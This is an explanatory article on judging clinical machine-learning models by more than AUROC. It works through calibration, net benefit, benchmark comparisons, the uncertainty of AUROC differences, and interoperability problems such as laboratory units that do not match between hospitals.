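# Judging clinical machine-learning models by more than performance: interoperability, generalisability, bias, run time and memory use

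## Clinical machine-learning models and how they are compared

A clinical machine-learning model is a program that learns from patient data to predict, detect or measure something used in care. Hospitals use such models to estimate a patient's risk of dying after an operation, outline organs on a scan, or find a diagnosis in a doctor's letter. Researchers usually compare a new model with the alternatives by a performance score, a single number for how well a model's outputs match the true answers on test data. In health research this score is most often the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), and researchers tend to call the model with the highest score the best.

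*Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* (2026), which compares models that predict hospital admission in older people, describes over-reliance on AUROC in choosing models as an underappreciated problem. Two models with nearly equal scores may differ in whether they can run at another hospital, how accurate they are there, which patients they predict poorly for, how long they take and how much memory they need. How much this matters depends on what the models do and how a comparison works.

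### Three kinds of model

A risk-prediction model estimates the probability that a patient will have a particular outcome. It uses structured health records, the coded fields of a hospital's electronic health record (EHR), such as age, diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results. The VOCAL-Penn score, for example, is a small risk calculator for people with cirrhosis, an advanced scarring of the liver, who face surgery. A clinician enters nine items, and the calculator returns the patient's risk of death and of decompensation, a sharp worsening of the liver disease, after the operation. Surgeons and liver specialists use these risks to help decide whether to operate. Larger models process the whole record automatically, and their warnings may go to a ward nurse or an emergency team.

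An organ-segmentation model takes in a scan, such as a CT or MRI, and labels every point as liver, kidney, tumour or background. A radiotherapy planner checks and corrects the resulting outline, then uses it to keep radiation away from healthy tissue. Drawing such outlines by hand is slow. For *Deploying clinical machine learning?*, Lu, Chang and colleagues (2021) interviewed seven practitioners who had worked on clinical products at two Boston hospitals. The paper gives automatic segmentation as an example of the kind of tool clinicians are most likely to appreciate, because it removes a chore.

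The third kind is a language model that turns free-text notes into filled-in fields, such as tumour markers, the spread of a cancer, and how well the patient copes with daily life. Researchers use these fields, as do cancer registrars, the staff who code cancer cases. *TRIALSCOPE* (2023), which describes a system for drawing research evidence from patient records, timed its extraction software on 48 patients with ten facts each. Its team also curated 44 records by hand, then compared the software's cost with that of a registrar paid $29 an hour. Clinicians now use language models directly as well. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) follows Scout, a tool that searches and summarises records across a health system for the physicians who read and act on its output. Between May and late September 2026, 3,258 practitioners completed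 the required training.

### From a cohort to a ranking

*Discussion on Comparing Machine Learning Models for Health Outcome Prediction* (Wojtusiak and Asadzadehzanjani, 2022) works through a typical comparison. The cohort, or group of patients studied, was 83,590 men who were at least 70 years old and alive on 1 January 2013. Their records came from the claims data of Medicare, the US public insurer for older people. The label, or outcome the models learned to predict, was whether each man died by the end of 2013, and about 7% did. The inputs were age, race and up to 18 years of diagnosis codes, grouped into 282 categories. They excluded data from 2013 because it could have revealed whether a man died that year.

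Defining a label takes several decisions. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (Pollet and McDermott, 2026) specifies each clinical task by a triggering event, a moment of prediction, a time horizon and, where needed, a rule that excludes patients who already have the condition. For example, a kidney-injury task might start at admission, predict after 24 hours, look 48 hours ahead and exclude patients whose kidneys have already failed. Changing one of these settings changes both the cohort and the scores, so two published AUROCs for "kidney injury" may not be comparable.

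A model can memorise its training cases, so the next step is to split the patients and test the model on held-out patients, whose records were not used to train it. Wojtusiak and Asadzadehzanjani used ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the patients into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set once.

The simplest of the four methods was logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. A decision tree sorts patients by a chain of yes-or-no questions and assigns a prediction to each group at the end. A random forest averages many such trees. Gradient boosting instead builds small trees one at a time, often for hundreds of rounds, fitting each new tree to the errors of the trees before it, and adds them all up to make the final prediction. *Beyond Comparing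 Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, 2025) describes XGBoost, a widely used implementation of gradient boosting, as computationally efficient and able to handle missing values by itself, which helps with hospital tables full of gaps, but harder for people to interpret than logistic regression.

Developers often pretrain large neural networks, which means first training them on unlabelled records with a task whose answer the records already contain, such as predicting the next event in a patient's history. A foundation model is a large model pretrained in this way and then adapted to many tasks. Developers can adapt it by fine-tuning, which continues to adjust the network's internal weights on labelled examples. They can also use linear probing, which needs less computing. It leaves the weights frozen and trains a simple classifier on the numbers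 the network produces from each patient's record.

Of the twelve entries in Pollet and McDermott's comparison, seven learned only from labelled examples, four combined pretraining with fine-tuning, and one used linear probing. Two entries use the same pretrained network, MOTOR, one with fine-tuning and the other with linear probing. Each row in a results table therefore represents a whole training procedure, from data preparation to final adaptation, and changing any step can change the model's ranking.

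### Scoring the held-out patients

The AUROC has a simple meaning in terms of pairs. Pick at random one patient who had the outcome and one who did not. The AUROC is the probability that the model gave the first a higher score than the second, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

S⁺ is the score of the patient with the outcome, and S⁻ is the score of the patient without it. The example below uses five invented patients and two invented models.

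| Patient | Died within a year | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| B | yes | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| C | no | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| D | no | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| E | no | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Patients A and B died and C, D and E survived, which makes six pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. Under model 1, A scores above C, D and E, which gives three correct pairs. B scores above D and E but below C, which gives two more. The AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If B had tied with C at 0.60, that pair would have counted as half and the AUROC would have been 5.5/6, or about 0.92.

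Model 2 has the same AUROC, since it ranks B above all three survivors and A above two of them. But if a doctor treats everyone who scores above 0.55, she treats A and misses B with model 1, and does the reverse with model 2. The AUROCs alone don't show this difference. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving them all would not change it. Calibration (whether predicted risks match observed rates) must therefore be checked separately.

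Models that outline organs are usually scored by Dice overlap, which is twice the volume shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two volumes. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If the model marks 100 millilitres and the expert marks 120, with 99 in common, the score is 0.90.

In the Medicare comparison, the gradient-boosted trees had the highest AUROC at 0.80, followed by the random forest at 0.78 and logistic regression at 0.76. The differences were statistically significant but small. In a hundred random pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without, the gradient-boosted trees would rank about two more pairs correctly than the random forest. Wojtusiak and Asadzadehzanjani gave no AUROC for the single decision tree because it produced only a yes or a no, and they think the measure is ill-defined for such a model.

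They also set three conditions for ranking models this way. The models must all run on the same cases, use the same unit for each row of data (for example, a patient rather than a visit), and predict the same outcome. Many informal comparisons break the first condition by comparing scores from separate papers.

### The argument against choosing by score alone

The case against ranking models on one score comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

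1. A model's worth in care depends on more than its performance score.
2. Models with close scores differ in those other properties.
3. The score does not reveal the differences.

So choosing by score alone can pick the wrong model.

*Five essential features for adoption of clinical risk prediction tools* (Khan, Bolas and Mahmud, 2025) gives some direct evidence that clinicians judge these tools by more than accuracy. It reports interviews of about half an hour each with 22 clinicians who care for patients with cirrhosis, on what makes them use a calculator such as VOCAL-Penn. The five themes were accuracy, efficiency, accessibility, transparency and generalisability. Clinicians wanted few inputs, a result in under a minute, and access from inside the record system or on a phone. Some worried that the data behind VOCAL-Penn, which came from US veterans, included few women. The sample is small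 and narrow, since 15 of the 22 were liver specialists and 20 worked at least partly in academic centres. The interviews also concern what makes clinicians adopt a tool, which is not quite the same as what makes it good for patients, because clinicians can adopt a tool that gives wrong predictions.

A model can only help patients if it is used. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a review of diagnostic and predictive tools, finds that accurate models do not guarantee a change in practice. A tool built into the record system may still achieve nothing if its output arrives too late or no one is responsible for acting on it. Lu and colleagues add that requirements vary with the setting, since an emergency department may need a faster answer than a program that works through routine cases in the background.

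Accuracy still matters. In experiments where patients, clinicians and the public choose between hypothetical AI tools, effectiveness is most often the strongest influence on the choice, although ease of use frequently comes first for decision-support tools. Judging models by more than performance assumes only that other qualities matter too, which seems safe.

The second premise will be true of some pairs of models and false of others. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Kamal, Talbert and colleagues, 2026) gives one example. The researchers trained XGBoost and random-forest models on a large dataset for trauma triage, the sorting of injured patients by urgency. The two kinds of model reached comparable accuracy, but explanations of their predictions showed that they relied on different logic, and each kind's logic stayed consistent when the researchers perturbed the training data. The researchers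 propose that developers first discard models that predict poorly and then choose among the rest by how well their reasoning agrees with clinical guidelines. The study is good evidence that models with similar accuracy can reason differently, but weaker evidence that the difference matters, since both lines of reasoning may be acceptable.

The third premise is partly a matter of definition, since the formula for the AUROC doesn't include run time or memory. In the five-patient example, two models have identical scores but make mistakes on different patients. The Medicare study has a real example of models missing different patients. For a second task, predicting which patients would make heavy use of medical services, Wojtusiak and Asadzadehzanjani trained gradient-boosted trees on two versions of the diagnosis data. One recorded only whether a diagnosis was present, and the other recorded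 when it first and last occurred. The model with dates was better at every threshold, but it missed 196 heavy users whom the model without dates correctly flagged. It correctly flagged 1,443 whom the model without dates missed.

A single performance score can still be a useful guide to a property it doesn't measure if the two are correlated. For example, if models that rank high at one hospital nearly always rank high at the next, then AUROC at the first hospital is a usable guide to their order elsewhere, and extra testing adds little. This has to be checked separately for each property. One example is enough to show that choosing by a single score can lead to a bad choice. But someone deciding how much effort to spend on further measurements needs to know how often those measurements would change the choice, and how much is lost when the choice is wrong.

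### Which method, or which model

People compare clinical machine-learning models to answer two questions, which need different evidence. A researcher may want to know which method is better in general, for instance whether gradient-boosted trees tend to beat logistic regression. A hospital wants to know which of several trained models to use, and it may have many to choose from. *External validation of 87 clinical prediction models supporting clinical decisions* cites a review that found 922 prediction models for breast cancer alone, most with a high risk of flaws in how their developers built or tested them.

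Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, make the distinction exact. Let A be a training method and fₙ the model it produces from n patients. The model's risk, R(fₙ), is its average error on new patients. The method's risk is the average of R(fₙ) over all the training sets of size n that one might have drawn:

Rₙ(A) = E[R(fₙ)]

One held-out test set is enough to estimate how well a particular trained model performs. It is much harder to estimate how well a method performs on average when trained on different sets of n patients. Luo and Barber prove that analysts who can only run a method and observe the results, without theory about its inner workings, cannot draw reliable conclusions about this average unless they have data on many times more than n patients. They prove similar limits for comparing two methods. A study that trains gradient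 boosting and logistic regression once each and tests them on held-out patients can therefore help a hospital choose between the two trained models, but it does not establish for researchers that one method is better than the other.

Researchers can learn more about how methods compare in general by repeating the comparison under many conditions. Pollet and McDermott tested the twelve entries in their comparison on ten clinical tasks and ten randomly generated ones in each of two public hospital datasets, MIMIC-IV and NWICU, though they did not systematically repeat the training with different random seeds. Hu cites a 2019 analysis of 145 comparisons on tabular data that found no gain in AUROC from machine learning over logistic regression. Hu argues that no method is best everywhere, because the result depends on the number of patients, the number of predictors and the quality of the data.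 If Hu is right, a hospital cannot simply adopt the method that performed best in published studies.

In *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models*, Salaudeen, Dorner and Hase (2025) point out that a ranking of methods still holds if errors in the test data affect all the methods alike, while judging a single model requires scores that are accurate in absolute terms. If a dataset misses a tenth of sepsis cases, the ranking of five methods may well stay the same, but a hospital would get the wrong figure for how many cases its chosen model will overlook.

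The hospital's question is easier to test. It can run the finished models on the records of a few thousand of its own past patients and, in the same trial, note whether each model ran at all, how long it took, how much memory it used and which patients' cases it got wrong.

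## What a performance score measures and what it leaves out

A hospital that runs several finished models on its own past patients gets, for each model, the predicted risks and the patients' actual outcomes. Many different scores can be calculated from these data. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses 32 of them, sorted into five domains. It recommends concentrating on discrimination, calibration and clinical utility (whether decisions guided by the model are better on average than decisions made without it). The other two domains are overall scores, which combine discrimination and calibration, and classification measures such as accuracy, which count right and wrong answers at one cut-off.

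AUROC measures only discrimination, so a model with a higher AUROC than another can still perform worse in a way that matters to patients, even leaving aside run time and memory.

### Two models with the same AUROC

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have the event that a model is meant to predict. The model assigns each patient one of three risks. A second model is identical except that it doubles every risk.

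| Group | Patients | Events | Observed rate | Risk from original model | Risk from doubled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 260 | 80 | 31% | 30% | 60% |
| Middle | 330 | 15 | 5% | 6% | 12% |
| Low | 410 | 5 | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Doubling the predicted risks doesn't change the order in which the model ranks patients, so both models have an AUROC of 0.825. But a doctor using the doubled model would tell a patient in the high group that her risk is 60%, when only 31% of such patients have the event.

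Van Calster and colleagues give a more extreme case using ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all of its risk estimates by 100 would put even a woman who almost certainly had cancer below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

The usual summary of calibration in machine learning is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts patients into groups by predicted risk and, in each group, compares the average predicted risk with the share of patients who had the event. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of the groups:

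ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × |average predicted risk in group g − observed rate in group g|

Here n_g is the number of patients in group g and n is the total. In the high group, the original model predicts 78 events (30% of 260) and 80 occur, a gap of 2. The gaps in the other two groups are 4.8 and 0.9 events, so the total is 7.7 events in 1,000 patients, which gives an ECE of 0.008. The doubled model's ECE is 0.104.

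A low ECE does not guarantee a good model. A model that gave all 1,000 patients a risk of 10% would have an ECE of zero if 100 of them had the event, but it could not tell any patient from another. ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the patients, and it doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low. The ratio of observed to expected events does show that. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its AUROC was 0.91 but the ratio was 1.23. The model ranked the women well but predicted about 80 too few cancers.

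Another common measure, the calibration slope, describes how widely a model's predicted risks are spread. Its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the high predictions are too high and the low ones too low, which *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of how correcting for rare outcomes affects risk models, treats as a sign of overfitting.

Calibration slope and expected calibration error (ECE) can rank models differently. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* compared three models on 63,347 older patients in UK primary care, after adjusting each model's outputs to improve calibration. A form of logistic regression had the best slope (0.817), followed by a random forest (0.759) and a neural network that tracks the timing of events (0.391). ECE gave the reverse order, with 0.008 for the neural network, 0.009 for the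 random forest and 0.013 for the regression. This is probably because ECE weights each group of patients by its size. If a model is about right for most patients, who have middling risks, it can be badly wrong about the few at the extremes and still have a small ECE. Those few may be the patients a clinician would act on, so a plot of predicted against observed risk is safer than any one number.

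The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared distance between the predicted risk, pᵢ, and the outcome, yᵢ, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, but what counts as a good score depends on how common the event is. If 10% of patients have the event, giving everyone a 10% risk scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. In the invented example, the original model scores 0.075 and the doubled model 0.099, so the doubled model does worse than giving everyone a 10% risk. A Brier score means little by itself, but Van Calster and colleagues consider it useful for comparing models on the same data.

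### Net benefit

Whether the doubled risks do any harm depends on what a doctor does with them. Suppose she treats everyone whose risk is at least 10%. By choosing that threshold she accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so a false positive costs a ninth of what a true positive is worth. Net benefit uses this exchange rate to put both on one scale:

Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

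TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and p is the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, p/(1 − p) is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. Among 1,000 patients, the original model flags only the high group, with 80 true positives and 180 false ones, so its net benefit is 0.080 − 0.180/9 = 0.06. The doubled model also puts the middle group over the threshold. It flags 95 true positives and 495 false ones, for a net benefit of 0.095 − 0.495/9 = 0.04. Its 315 extra false positives cancel out 35 true positives, but it gains only 15, so its net benefit is lower by the equivalent of 20 true positives per 1,000 patients.

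A hospital can always treat nobody or treat everybody without using a model. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. Treating all 1,000 patients in the example gives 0.100 − 0.900/9, which is also zero. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2026) therefore uses the difference between a model's net benefit and that of the better of these two defaults.

Doctors and patients disagree about thresholds, so analysts usually calculate net benefit over a range of them and plot the results as a decision curve. For the invented models, four points on the curve look like this:

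| Threshold for acting | Original model | Doubled model | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.035 | 0.035 | −0.125 |
| 40% | 0 | −0.040 | −0.500 |

The models perform equally well at thresholds of 5% and 20%, because doubling the risks moves no group across either one. Poor calibration does harm only where it changes a decision. At 40%, the doubled model is worse than no model, because it recommends treatment for 260 patients whose real risk is about 31%, and the treatment is worthwhile only above 40%.

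A model's gain in net benefit can also be much smaller than its AUROC might suggest. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer and 164 women without it, a net benefit of 0.44. Advanced surgery for all 894 women would have given 0.43. The model therefore added only about 14 net true positives per 1,000 women, despite an AUROC of 0.91. The gain was small because nearly half of the women had cancer, and at so low a threshold operating on everyone is already a reasonable policy.

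Other models help only decision-makers who use certain risk thresholds. *COMBIO* (2026) reports that the net benefit of its risk score, which is computed from routine laboratory results, was positive over only part of the threshold range and approached zero at higher thresholds for diabetes and iron overload.

AUROC is a poor guide to a model's usefulness. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) examines the area under the net benefit curve, which summarises usefulness across thresholds. It proves that the highest possible value of this area rises with AUROC, while the lowest does not depend on AUROC. A model therefore needs a high AUROC to be very useful, but it can have one and still be useless.

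### Discrimination and calibration in the FoMoH benchmark

The invented models were designed to differ. *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) compares six foundation models to see how often real ones do. Its benchmark, called FoMoH, uses the records of about 6.7 million patients at Columbia University's medical centre in New York, and MIMIC-IV, which covers hospital stays in Boston.

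They pretrained every model from scratch on each dataset and kept the models to a similar size, about 120 million parameters (adjustable weights). They then used linear probing, with up to 100,000 labelled records per task. The 14 tasks were death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, a stay of more than a week, and 11 diagnoses such as stroke, type 2 diabetes and pancreatic cancer. For each diagnosis they included only patients already at risk. For stroke, for example, these were people with conditions such as high blood pressure or diabetes. This makes prediction harder but closer to what a clinician needs. Only six of the tasks were suitable for MIMIC-IV.

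The baseline for each task was the best of four conventional models (logistic regression or gradient-boosted trees, on two kinds of table). Choosing the best gives the baseline a slight advantage. The table shows each entry's average rank among the seven, where 1 is best.

| Model | Discrimination, Columbia | Calibration, Columbia | Discrimination, MIMIC-IV | Calibration, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
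| MOTOR | 1.79 | 4.71 | 1.33 | 4.67 |
| CEHR-GPT | 3.43 | 2.86 | 2.00 | 4.17 |
| Best baseline | 3.57 | 3.00 | 4.33 | 4.67 |
| Llama | 3.79 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 2.83 |
| Mamba | 3.86 | 3.36 | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| CEHR-BERT | 4.71 | 4.64 | 5.00 | 3.83 |
| CORE-BEHRT | 6.86 | 6.43 | 6.83 | 4.83 |

MOTOR, which is pretrained to predict when each of about 8,000 medical codes will next appear in a patient's record, clearly ranks first on discrimination at both sites. But its average rank on calibration is second worst at Columbia, ahead of only CORE-BEHRT. At MIMIC-IV, it ties with the baseline on calibration, just ahead of CORE-BEHRT.

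Ranks don't show the size of the differences, though, and most of the differences in calibration here were small. With 100,000 labelled records, the average calibration error at Columbia was about 0.01 for every entry except CORE-BEHRT, at 0.02. In predicting high blood pressure, MOTOR had nearly twice the baseline's expected calibration error (0.023 against 0.012), but few hospitals should reject it for that, because its AUROC was much better (0.774 against 0.731) and its Brier score slightly better (0.083 against 0.085).

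The gap grows when labels are scarce. With a small number of labelled records at Columbia, MOTOR's average AUROC was 0.69 and the baseline's was 0.63, but MOTOR's calibration error was 0.08 and the baseline's was 0.04. On MIMIC-IV, the calibration errors were 0.11 for MOTOR and 0.06 for the baseline. A hospital that wants to call the riskiest patients first would still prefer MOTOR, since it only needs to rank them. The choice is harder for a hospital that wants to tell patients their risk, because MOTOR's predicted probabilities are less well calibrated.

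Hospitals can often fix poor calibration with little effort. Logistic recalibration fits a simple curve that adjusts a model's predicted risks without changing the order of the patients, so it cannot lower the AUROC. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX this way, every measure on which correct probabilities score best either improved or stayed the same. But recalibration needs patients with known outcomes, and in FoMoH calibration was worst where labels were few.

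Jeanselme and colleagues also tabulated what developers had measured in 16 earlier reports of foundation models for health records. Fifteen reported discrimination, two calibration and two fairness across groups of patients. Only the original report on MOTOR covered all three. Calibration was neglected before foundation models too. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63% of prediction models came with a measure of discrimination and 36% with one of calibration. So for most published models, it is unknown whether ranking by calibration would give a different order from ranking by AUROC.

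### How large a lead has to be

Even on discrimination alone, a higher score may not mean a better model, because test patients are a sample and another sample would have given different AUROCs. In their 2026 editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues complain that researchers compare models on single scores, often given to two or three decimal places, as if these were exact.

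Pollet and McDermott give a rule of thumb for the size of the error. A model ranks each pair of patients either correctly or not, and a yes-or-no result with probability A (here the AUROC) has variance A(1 − A), which is never more than 1/4. The rarer kind of patient, usually those with the event, limits how much the pairs can reveal. If there are N of them, the standard error, the typical distance between the measured AUROC and the true one, is at most about

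1 / (2√N)

With 150 cases this comes to 0.041, and with 40 cases to 0.079. Pollet and McDermott used these figures to decide which tasks were large enough to include, not as exact margins of error. The true error is smaller when AUROC is high.

One of the study's tasks was to predict circulatory failure in intensive care, with 45 cases in the test set. The five best models had AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.901, a spread of about 0.02, but by the rule each could have a standard error of up to 0.075. This task's AUROC is therefore not a sound basis for choosing among the five. The top model, gradient-boosted trees working on a very wide table, also had the best average in all four of the study's combinations of dataset and task type, which is much better evidence for it than its lead on circulatory failure. The UK comparison had far more cases. About a fifth of its patients had an emergency admission,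 roughly 12,700 in the test set, so the standard error is below 0.005, and the regression's lead over the random forest (0.733 against 0.710) is much larger than that.

The rule is too pessimistic for comparing two models on the same patients. Some patients are hard to predict for any model, such as a healthy man of 70 who dies suddenly, and if the sample happens to contain many of them, both AUROCs fall together. The error in the difference depends on how strongly the two errors are correlated:

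SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Suppose two models' AUROCs each have a standard error of 0.04. If the models were tested on different patients, the correlation r between the AUROCs is 0 and the standard error of their difference is 0.057, so a lead of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. If they were tested on the same patients and r is 0.9, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.018, and the same lead is more than twice that.

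Analysts often estimate this error by bootstrapping. They draw patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until they have a new set of the same size. They then score every model on it, record the differences and repeat. Pollet and McDermott did this 2,000 times, with the same draw of patients for all their models. Such a paired comparison requires every model's predictions for the same patients.

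Pairing removes only the chance differences that come from which patients are in the test set. In the UK study, the random forest scored higher than the regression in cross-validation (0.734 against 0.705) but lower on the test set. The study had too many patients for sampling error to explain the reversal. The researchers had given extra weight to patients with the event when they fitted the models for the final test, and this change in training may be the cause.

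A lead that could be due to chance does not prove that two models are equally good, especially in a small test set, where almost any lead could be due to chance. It is better to decide beforehand how large a loss in performance would be acceptable. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) does this for heart transplant patients, with the aim of replacing complex models with nomograms, charts from which a clinician can read off a risk by hand. The researchers accepted a nomogram if it kept more than 90% of the original model's discrimination above chance. If the original had an AUROC of 0.80, which is 0.30 above chance, the nomogram would need more than 0.77. The confidence interval, not only the estimate, had to be above this threshold, and they calculated it from patients whom both versions had scored. A hospital could set a margin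 in the same way and choose among the models within it on speed, memory or ease of use.

### Which measures to report

Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every study of a risk model report four things:

- the AUROC
- a plot of predicted against observed risk, smoothed so that it does not depend on how the analyst groups patients
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
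- a plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for patients with and without the event

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, keeps the same four. The researchers also ask that studies report confidence intervals (except for net benefit, where statisticians disagree about using them) and follow a reporting checklist. They cite earlier advice to have at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group, and note that comparing the calibration of two models often requires more patients.

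They warn against 15 of the 32 measures. Most of these are improper, meaning that a model can, on average, score better than one that gives the correct probabilities. Accuracy, for example, is improper unless the threshold for acting is 50%. The F1 score, a popular average of the share of flagged patients who have the event and the share of events flagged, also ignores patients whom the model correctly does not flag. Recalibrating ADNEX made its risks more accurate, yet most of the summary measures of classification got worse, so a researcher choosing by F1 would have preferred the version with the less accurate risks.

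Cabitza and colleagues call AUROC misleading because it gives equal weight to thresholds that no doctor would use. They prefer to select models by the clinically relevant part of the curve, or by average net benefit over a sensible range of thresholds. Van Calster and colleagues reply to this kind of criticism that AUROC has a clear meaning and was never supposed to measure usefulness. They reject scores for part of the curve because the lowest acceptable sensitivity depends on how common the disease is and how many false alarms come with that sensitivity. Their argument seems stronger, but the disagreement makes little difference in practice, since both groups want calibration and net benefit reported at thresholds that clinicians use.

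The guidance covers models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, so it does not establish which scores suit models that outline organs or extract fields from doctors' letters.

### What better measures cannot repair

If choosing a model by AUROC goes wrong because AUROC is a narrow measure, better performance measures may be only part of the remedy. A hospital could report calibration and net benefit and choose the model with the highest net benefit at its own threshold without checking interoperability, run time or memory use.

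This would solve much of the problem, because it would catch the doubled model and expose a model that adds nothing to treating everyone. But van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues argue that a model can keep good discrimination and calibration after a hospital adopts it and still harm patients. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will die even if surgeons operate. The surgeons stop operating on them, the patients die, and the predictions look accurate. Net benefit has the same problem, because its formula assumes that acting on a true positive helps.

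The larger gap is that analysts normally calculate all of these scores from a finished file of predictions, which does not show how long each prediction took or what machine produced it. Nor does an average over all patients show whether the errors fall mainly on one group. In principle, measuring net benefit on the working system would account for delays and failures. If 20 of the original model's 80 true warnings in the invented example arrived after the event, its net benefit would drop from 0.06 to 0.04, the same loss as from doubling every risk. But to know which warnings would be late, the hospital has to time the model on its own computers, so net benefit does not remove the need to measure run time.

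Some models cannot be scored on a new institution's data. MOTOR's developers have published a version trained on records from Stanford, and Jeanselme and colleagues wanted to test it at Columbia. They could not, because they did not have enough information about the units of the laboratory results in its training data.

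## Interoperability: whether a model can run on another hospital's data

Interoperability is whether a model can read and correctly interpret data from another hospital or record system. It differs from generalisability, which is whether the model's performance holds there. A model may run at a second hospital but predict badly because the patients are sicker or the doctors treat them differently. It may also fail to run because the second hospital stores laboratory results under different names, even if the relationships it learned hold there.

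In the Columbia benchmark, Jeanselme and colleagues could not test the published version of MOTOR, the model that an AUROC ranking would have picked, because its laboratory units were undocumented. They could run a published Mamba model, also trained on Stanford records, but it predicted worse than the same kind of model trained locally.

### What has to match

A hospital can run someone else's model only if its data match the model's file format, codes, units and definitions, and each input is available when the prediction is made.

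The file format determines where the software looks for the patient, the time and the result. One hospital may store a row for each laboratory test, while another stores a row for each blood sample, with a column for every test. Format errors are the least dangerous kind because they usually crash the program.

Codes are harder, because the same event can have many names. *PORTER* (Guo, Vettese and colleagues, 2026) used two versions of records from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids), one with the hospital's own names (105,551 distinct clinical concepts) and one with the names of a research standard (15,516). When the researchers wrote out each event as a short description, the two versions shared only two descriptions, although they covered the same patients. Even a single naming system changes over time. Columbia's records run from 1986 to 2023 and include diagnoses in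 both ICD-9 and its successor, ICD-10. Jeanselme and colleagues converted the old codes with an official table, choosing the most frequent new code when there were several matches and dropping codes that were missing from the table.

A model also needs units for its numbers and definitions for its labels. At Columbia, 5.3% of laboratory tests had no unit and 14.3% had no numerical value. The researchers kept these events but marked the value as missing. Guo and colleagues defined an abnormal laboratory result by each hospital's own reference range, the span of values it considers normal, so "low haemoglobin" may not mean the same thing at a children's hospital and an adult one.

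The last layer is whether each input exists when the model has to make its prediction. A research database holds data from the whole admission, including what staff entered at the end. Hospital coders, for example, often assign billing diagnoses after the patient has gone home. A model that relies on those diagnoses can score well on past records but lack them when it is used at the bedside.

### A creatinine result in the wrong unit

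Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, so a high level suggests that they are failing. Laboratories in the United States usually report it in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and those in Canada and much of Europe in micromoles per litre (µmol/L). One mole of creatinine weighs about 113.1 grams, so a healthy result of 1.0 mg/dL converts as follows:

1.0 mg/dL = 10 mg/L = (10 / 113.1) mmol/L = 0.0884 mmol/L = 88.4 µmol/L

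Suppose a model trained on creatinine in mg/dL receives a value of 88.4 from a hospital that reports it in µmol/L. A level of 4.0 mg/dL is already one of the criteria for the most severe stage of acute kidney injury, so the model will treat a healthy patient as having extreme kidney failure.

No score at the home hospital would reveal a unit mismatch, because the held-out patients there have their results in the same unit as the training patients. Even an AUROC from the second hospital might not reveal it. If the model is a logistic regression with creatinine as its only input, multiplying every value by 88.4 doesn't change the AUROC, because the patients stay in the same order. But nearly every predicted risk will be close to 100%, which a calibration plot would show. In a decision tree, a rule such as "creatinine above 1.5" becomes true for everyone, since even a low level of 0.5 mg/dL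 is recorded as 44 µmol/L, and the tree can no longer use creatinine to tell patients apart.

The opposite mistake is probably more dangerous, because staff soon notice a model that raises the alarm for everybody but may not notice one that fails to raise an alarm. If a model trained on creatinine in µmol/L receives 5.0 mg/dL from a patient with failing kidneys, it will treat the patient as having almost no creatinine in the blood.

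### What OMOP, FHIR and MEDS standardise

Three standards deal with parts of the problem. The oldest, the OMOP Common Data Model (from the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership), gives researchers a shared set of tables and vocabulary, so the same query can run at many hospitals. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Health AI Has a Standards Problem. Researchers Want to Fix It* reports that the model has 400 fields in 40 tables.

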